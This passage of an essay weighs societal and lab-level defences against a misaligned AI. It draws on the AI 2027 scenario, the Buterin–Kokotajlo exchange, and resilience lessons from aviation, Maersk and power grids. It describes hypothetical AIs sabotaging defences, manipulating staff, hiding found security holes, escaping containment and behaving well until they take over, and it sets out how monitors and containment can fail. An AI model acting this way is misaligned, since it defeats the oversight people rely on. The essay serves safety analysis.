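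The factories are a more doubtful step. A million robots a month is about 1,200 times the rate at which manufacturers made humanoid robots in early 2025. Reaching it would take about ten doublings in less than four years, although Kokotajlo and colleagues expect a self-sufficient robot economy to double only about once a year. They attribute the faster growth to converting existing factories, as the United States did in the Second World War, and to trading with the human economy. The total is not absurd, since car makers already build tens of millions of vehicles a year. But the conversion needs willing governments, investors and workers, and the scenario depends on hardly any of them refusing.

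### Buterin's objection

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepts much of the AI 2027 scenario for the sake of argument but disputes its ending. He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. The scenario also has medicine curing cancer and even ageing by 2029, and a world with medicine that good should be able to detect a new infection. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings.

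Buterin does not expect people to win such a war cleanly, but he thinks a high chance that its attack would partly fail could be enough to deter an AI that already held a powerful position. To help people resist persuasion, he wants them to have their own AI systems, which run locally and act in their interests, so that a slightly weaker AI can check the strongest one's claims. Politicians, civil servants and programmers would need these most urgently.

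He says all this can work only if the dominant AI does not control every police force and army, cannot hack all their defences at once, and does not control public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to prepare.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replies that by 2028 the scenario has no independent second-strongest AI. He imagines that the leading companies have absorbed or crushed their competitors, so the same misaligned systems would develop the new defences and could sabotage them. A rival six months behind would probably be too far behind to help, and it would also need a trustworthy AI. He expects that making one would delay a company by more than three months. Hardened networks would not be enough either, because a France with an unhackable power grid would still face an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies.

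Kokotajlo concedes that the real ending would probably be messier than the one in the story, and that slower progress would leave more time for defence. Tom Davidson, one of the commenters, thinks a six-month lag matters less than Kokotajlo says, because rolling out physical infrastructure takes years even for the leader. He also suggests that OpenBrain's staff could check for sabotage by asking human experts for the 50 most promising defences, asking the AI for its own list, and being suspicious if it left out a good one. Kokotajlo answers that the AI would fund plenty of impressive projects and neglect only those that threatened it, and that the staff would never agree that this proved bad intent. He accepts that things would be different if the whole company distrusted the AI.

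How much a lag matters depends on how progress accelerates, as Buterin explained to 80,000 Hours. If every AI's capability doubles every three months, a rival one month behind always has about 80 per cent of the leader's capability. If instead the leader's capability after t months is 1/(12 − t) and the rival's is 1/(13 − t), the leader is 8 per cent ahead at the start, twice as capable after 11 months, and 11 times as capable three days before the end of the year. The formula goes to infinity at 12 months, which no real system can do. In a newer scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two strong rivals that start 2027 only one month behind.

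Buterin is right about the bioweapons, because the story gives no good reason why such an advanced world would fail to detect them. But people have already lost control by the time the bioweapons are used. The robots could overpower humans in 2029, and Consensus-1 manages the economy that would have to produce the filters. Buterin's defences would matter most before 2028, while people still controlled the factories and could install the filters themselves.

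### How good would the defence have to be?

The simulations of 73 Easting support both sides of the dispute over whether a large information advantage is decisive. When both Iraqi errors were corrected, the battle changed from a massacre of the Iraqis to a fight in which US forces also took heavy losses. Prepared people might therefore reduce the effect of an AI's information advantage without matching it. They could deny the AI access to weapons, keep independent monitors and rehearse a shutdown, all without being as intelligent as the AI.

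However, correcting only one error hardly helped, and if an AI's lead is large enough, defending against it might require a standard that no society can reach. Governments and companies have millions of employees, and some of them will always reuse a password or skip a check.

Some industries do come close to a faultless record. US passenger airlines went almost sixteen years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a crash that killed more than one person, although their pilots and mechanics made mistakes every day. Several layers of checks meant that one mistake rarely caused a crash. But the industry learned its methods from decades of accidents, and hazards such as bad weather don't adapt to exploit gaps in an airline's procedures. Aviation shows that a society can make ordinary errors survivable, but not that it could do so against an intelligent opponent.

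The airlines' example also suggests that people don't have to be faultless if the system can absorb their errors. The Iraqis at 73 Easting had little behind their front line to absorb theirs. Armies have developed several ways to survive their own mistakes, and most of these ways have civilian equivalents.

### Civilian versions of military methods

Hardening means changing systems and habits in advance so that an attacker finds fewer weaknesses. Dispersal is the simplest example. War cut researchers off from a seed bank near Aleppo in Syria, but they had already stored duplicates of its collection in a vault on the Norwegian island of Spitsbergen. From 2015 they withdrew seeds and grew new stocks in Lebanon and Morocco.

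The shipping company Maersk also had copies in many places, but they protected it much less because the same attack could reach nearly all of them. About 150 servers around the world held its directory of users and access rights, and they constantly updated one another. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware wiped almost all of them. One in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected it. Rival AI systems may likewise fail to check one another if they share the same weaknesses. A commenter on Kokotajlo's page points out that even hundreds of AI companies would be training their systems on similar data with similar methods.

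Maersk kept working partly by hand while it rebuilt its network after a cyberattack. It reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days, and its shipping volume fell by only about a fifth, but the attack cost it between $250 million and $300 million. When ransomware hit the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro in 2019, retired employees who remembered the paper procedures came back to help. This worked because the company had automated recently enough that such people were still around. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, iced-up sensors made the autopilot disconnect over the Atlantic, and pilots with little training in manual flying at high altitude lost control of a working aircraft, killing all 228 people aboard. A manual fallback therefore needs regular practice, which an organisation is likely to drop when the automatic system never fails.

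Important information is harder to conceal because people can combine harmless data to reveal a secret. In November 2017 the fitness company Strava published a world map of its users' exercise routes. In parts of Syria and Afghanistan most of those users were foreign soldiers, so their jogging routes outlined military bases. Secrecy can still give defenders time, as it did while the largest web hosts fixed the PHP flaws. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 learns to manipulate OpenBrain's managers partly from the company's emails and chat messages. A real company could keep its plans for testing and monitoring a model on systems that the model can't read, although this would also stop staff from using the model to improve the tests.

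Reserves tend to disappear once an emergency has passed. The US government's emergency stockpile gave out about 85 million N95 masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and never properly replaced them. When Covid-19 arrived, it had only about 12 million. Useful reserves for defence against AI would include spare electrical transformers, food, medicines, and computers that have never been connected to a network.

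Financial exchanges have years of experience limiting what software may do alone. On 6 May 2010 automated trading helped push American share prices down by about 9 per cent within the day, much of it in a few minutes. An exchange in Chicago automatically paused trading in the most important share futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover. But the prospect of a pause can also make a fall worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets after a 7 per cent fall. Investors rushed to sell before the markets closed, and the authorities suspended the rule within a week. An AI that expected people to restrict it soon might also act before they did, so it is safer to set limits before a system has much power than to add them in a crisis.

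Shortly after 2.14 p.m. on 14 August 2003, the alarm software at an American power company crashed. The company's operators received no alarms and assumed that the grid was fine, misreading silence much as the Iraqis had. About two hours later, a blackout cut off power to 50 million people in the United States and Canada. In the nineteenth century, railway engineers had already found a way to stop failed equipment from looking like an all-clear. In a standard track circuit, an electric current through the rails keeps the signal clear, so a train, a broken rail or a dead battery turns it red.

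### Repairing software and stopping disease

Buterin thinks AI will eventually favour the defender in software security, although most experts expect software always to contain flaws. If programmers have bug-finding AI as good as the attackers', they can check every program before they release it. He expects flaws to remain where it is hard to specify what the software should do, and in programs that don't matter much for security. But he thinks people could almost eliminate flaws from the small amount of code their lives depend on.

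Engineers have already proved mathematically that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. In a US military research programme, hackers who controlled one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer could not reach the flight controls, because seL4 kept the parts separate. seL4 has under 10,000 lines of code, and proving it correct took more than ten person-years of work. AI should greatly reduce that work. But a proof doesn't cover mistakes in the specification or faults in the hardware, so Buterin also wants better ways to verify chips.

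He adds that if 100 million superintelligent copies can't write code without such flaws, superintelligence must be much weaker than *AI 2027* assumes. This is a good argument that the copies could write such code, but it doesn't address Kokotajlo's worry that they might leave in a flaw on purpose.

For disease, Buterin estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate notice of infection by a factor of 3, and even a crude boost to people's immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 18, which is just enough to stop measles from spreading, since one person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity.

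The estimate assumes that the measures reach everyone. If half of all transmission happened in places without clean air, the air measures would cut transmission only to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625 of its original level, and the total reduction would fall from 18-fold to about 7-fold. Each measles case could then infect up to 2.5 others, and the epidemic would grow.

Disinfecting the air in one building may protect people much less if they also infect one another elsewhere. During a measles epidemic in 1941, about 13 per cent of susceptible children caught measles in Philadelphia classrooms with ultraviolet lamps near the ceiling, compared with about 54 per cent in classrooms without them. Later trials elsewhere found much less benefit, probably because children also infected one another on buses and outside school.

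The bioweapons in *AI 2027* spread without causing symptoms, so nobody has a reason to see a doctor. PCR, the usual laboratory test, finds only the genetic sequences it is designed to detect. Buterin therefore wants routine sequencing of all the genetic material in environmental samples, which could reveal an unknown virus before anyone fell ill. Air filters and lamps also work on pathogens that nobody has identified.

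### Containment at AI developers

An AI that escapes is much harder to stop than one still on its developer's computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects to every job in which a research model produces output. It can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also stops the models if Control Room itself goes down, so disabling Control Room would not keep them running.

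The 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to act. Anthropic discovered one of the Claude break-ins only about seven months later, and a faster switch would not have helped before then. The system also covers only OpenAI's research computers, so it could not stop a copy that had already moved elsewhere.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. It makes sense to use these models because they are the best hackers available, but a misaligned one could report most of the holes it finds and keep some for its own use. *AI 2027* illustrates the danger with Agent-4, which runs its company's cybersecurity. OpenAI could reduce this risk by having people and models from other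 developers test the same containment and comparing the results.

OpenAI also wants written evidence of safety before any frontier training run continues. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* compares this to the practice in aviation and nuclear power, but says that matching their rigour is still a goal because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met most of these standards. In its policy, it promises that if a model reaches a critical level of risk, it will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) notes that this promise is voluntary, although the EU's AI Act requires frontier developers to have such a policy. Some experts thought in July that OpenAI had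 already passed that threshold.

### Would hardening work?

Repairing a single weakness may achieve very little. When an attacker has many kinds of tools and a defender has many kinds of faults, the attacker has many ways to match a tool to a fault, as Biddle found in the Gulf War. Suppose an AI has five routes to control, with chances of success of 90, 85, 80, 75 and 70 per cent, and picks the best. If people close the first route completely, the AI's chance of success falls only to 85 per cent. It is still 70 per cent after four repairs, and falls to zero only after the fifth. A government that judged a repair programme by its early results might cancel it before the repair that brings most of the benefit.

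This is a good reason to start with measures that block several routes at once. An AI that gets control by hacking, persuasion or permission still needs electricity and computers, so a reliable way to cut off its computing power would help against all three. Independent armies and power grids would also help against several routes. But the example also assumes people know all five routes.

Defenders usually learn from their losses. The Taliban began to use camouflage after two weeks of bombing, and the airlines improved after crashes. But a first serious attack by a superintelligence might leave nobody in a position to learn. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that trial and error would be too slow if AI compressed a century of progress into a decade. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations,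 thought the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

Smaller incidents can give people practice before a large one. After the escapes in 2026, OpenAI paused training and changed its containment, and Anthropic tested new monitors on the behaviour it had missed. Such incidents help people prepare for reckless systems, but less so for patient ones. In *AI 2027*, the AI behaves well for years, people trust it more with each peaceful week, and the public laughs at those who had predicted disasters. The absence of incidents might also mean that the AI is safe, and people would have no easy way to tell a safe AI from a patient one.

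People don't always learn from disasters. Yudkowsky disagrees with those who expect defensive AI to stay ahead of destructive AI. He points out that even after Covid-19, governments neither shut down the research that makes viruses more dangerous nor invested massively in fast defences.

Organisations can also practise without waiting for an attack. Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that randomly switches off the company's servers during working hours, so its engineers have to build services that keep running when servers fail. When part of Amazon's cloud failed in April 2011, Netflix stayed online while several other large websites went down. A government could similarly make each ministry work without AI for one unannounced day a year. The exercise would show which jobs staff could no longer do without AI, before anyone had to switch off a system for real.

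Buterin also warns that some defences could help the attacker. He would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", because a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it. Kokotajlo partly disagrees, arguing that societies deal with murder mostly by catching murderers, since nobody could make everyone wear body armour. He thinks the most powerful AI systems at any time have to be trustworthy. The right choice probably depends on the threat. Clean air protects people from a virus whoever releases it, but no such defence would protect them from an AI that already commanded their army.

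### Who would pay

Developers bear some of the cost of containment directly. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that safety monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power OpenAI needs during development, and that the company has said it won't pass the cost directly to customers. If computing power were the only limit, a developer with a fixed supply would complete only ten months of its planned work in a year. The two lost months equal OpenBrain's whole lead over DeepCent when OpenBrain's committee votes. A company that adopts monitoring could therefore lose the race to one that doesn't, and a rule that binds every developer would put each of them at much less of a competitive disadvantage.

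Outside the AI companies, the people who pay for hardening often aren't the ones who benefit. The owner of an office building buys the air filters, but the filters mainly protect the tenants and everyone they meet from infection. A power company that keeps spare transformers and trains staff to work by hand has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, and if the grid fails, its customers bear most of the losses. Regulators can require such measures and let companies add the cost to bills, as they already do for much of the grid's maintenance. Small hospitals and towns would mostly need public money.

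Many of these measures would be worth having even if no AI ever attacked, because cleaner air reduces flu and offline backups help organisations recover from ordinary ransomware. Limits on delegation are harder to fund because they make an organisation slower and less profitable every day, and they mainly protect against a danger that many voters and shareholders doubt.
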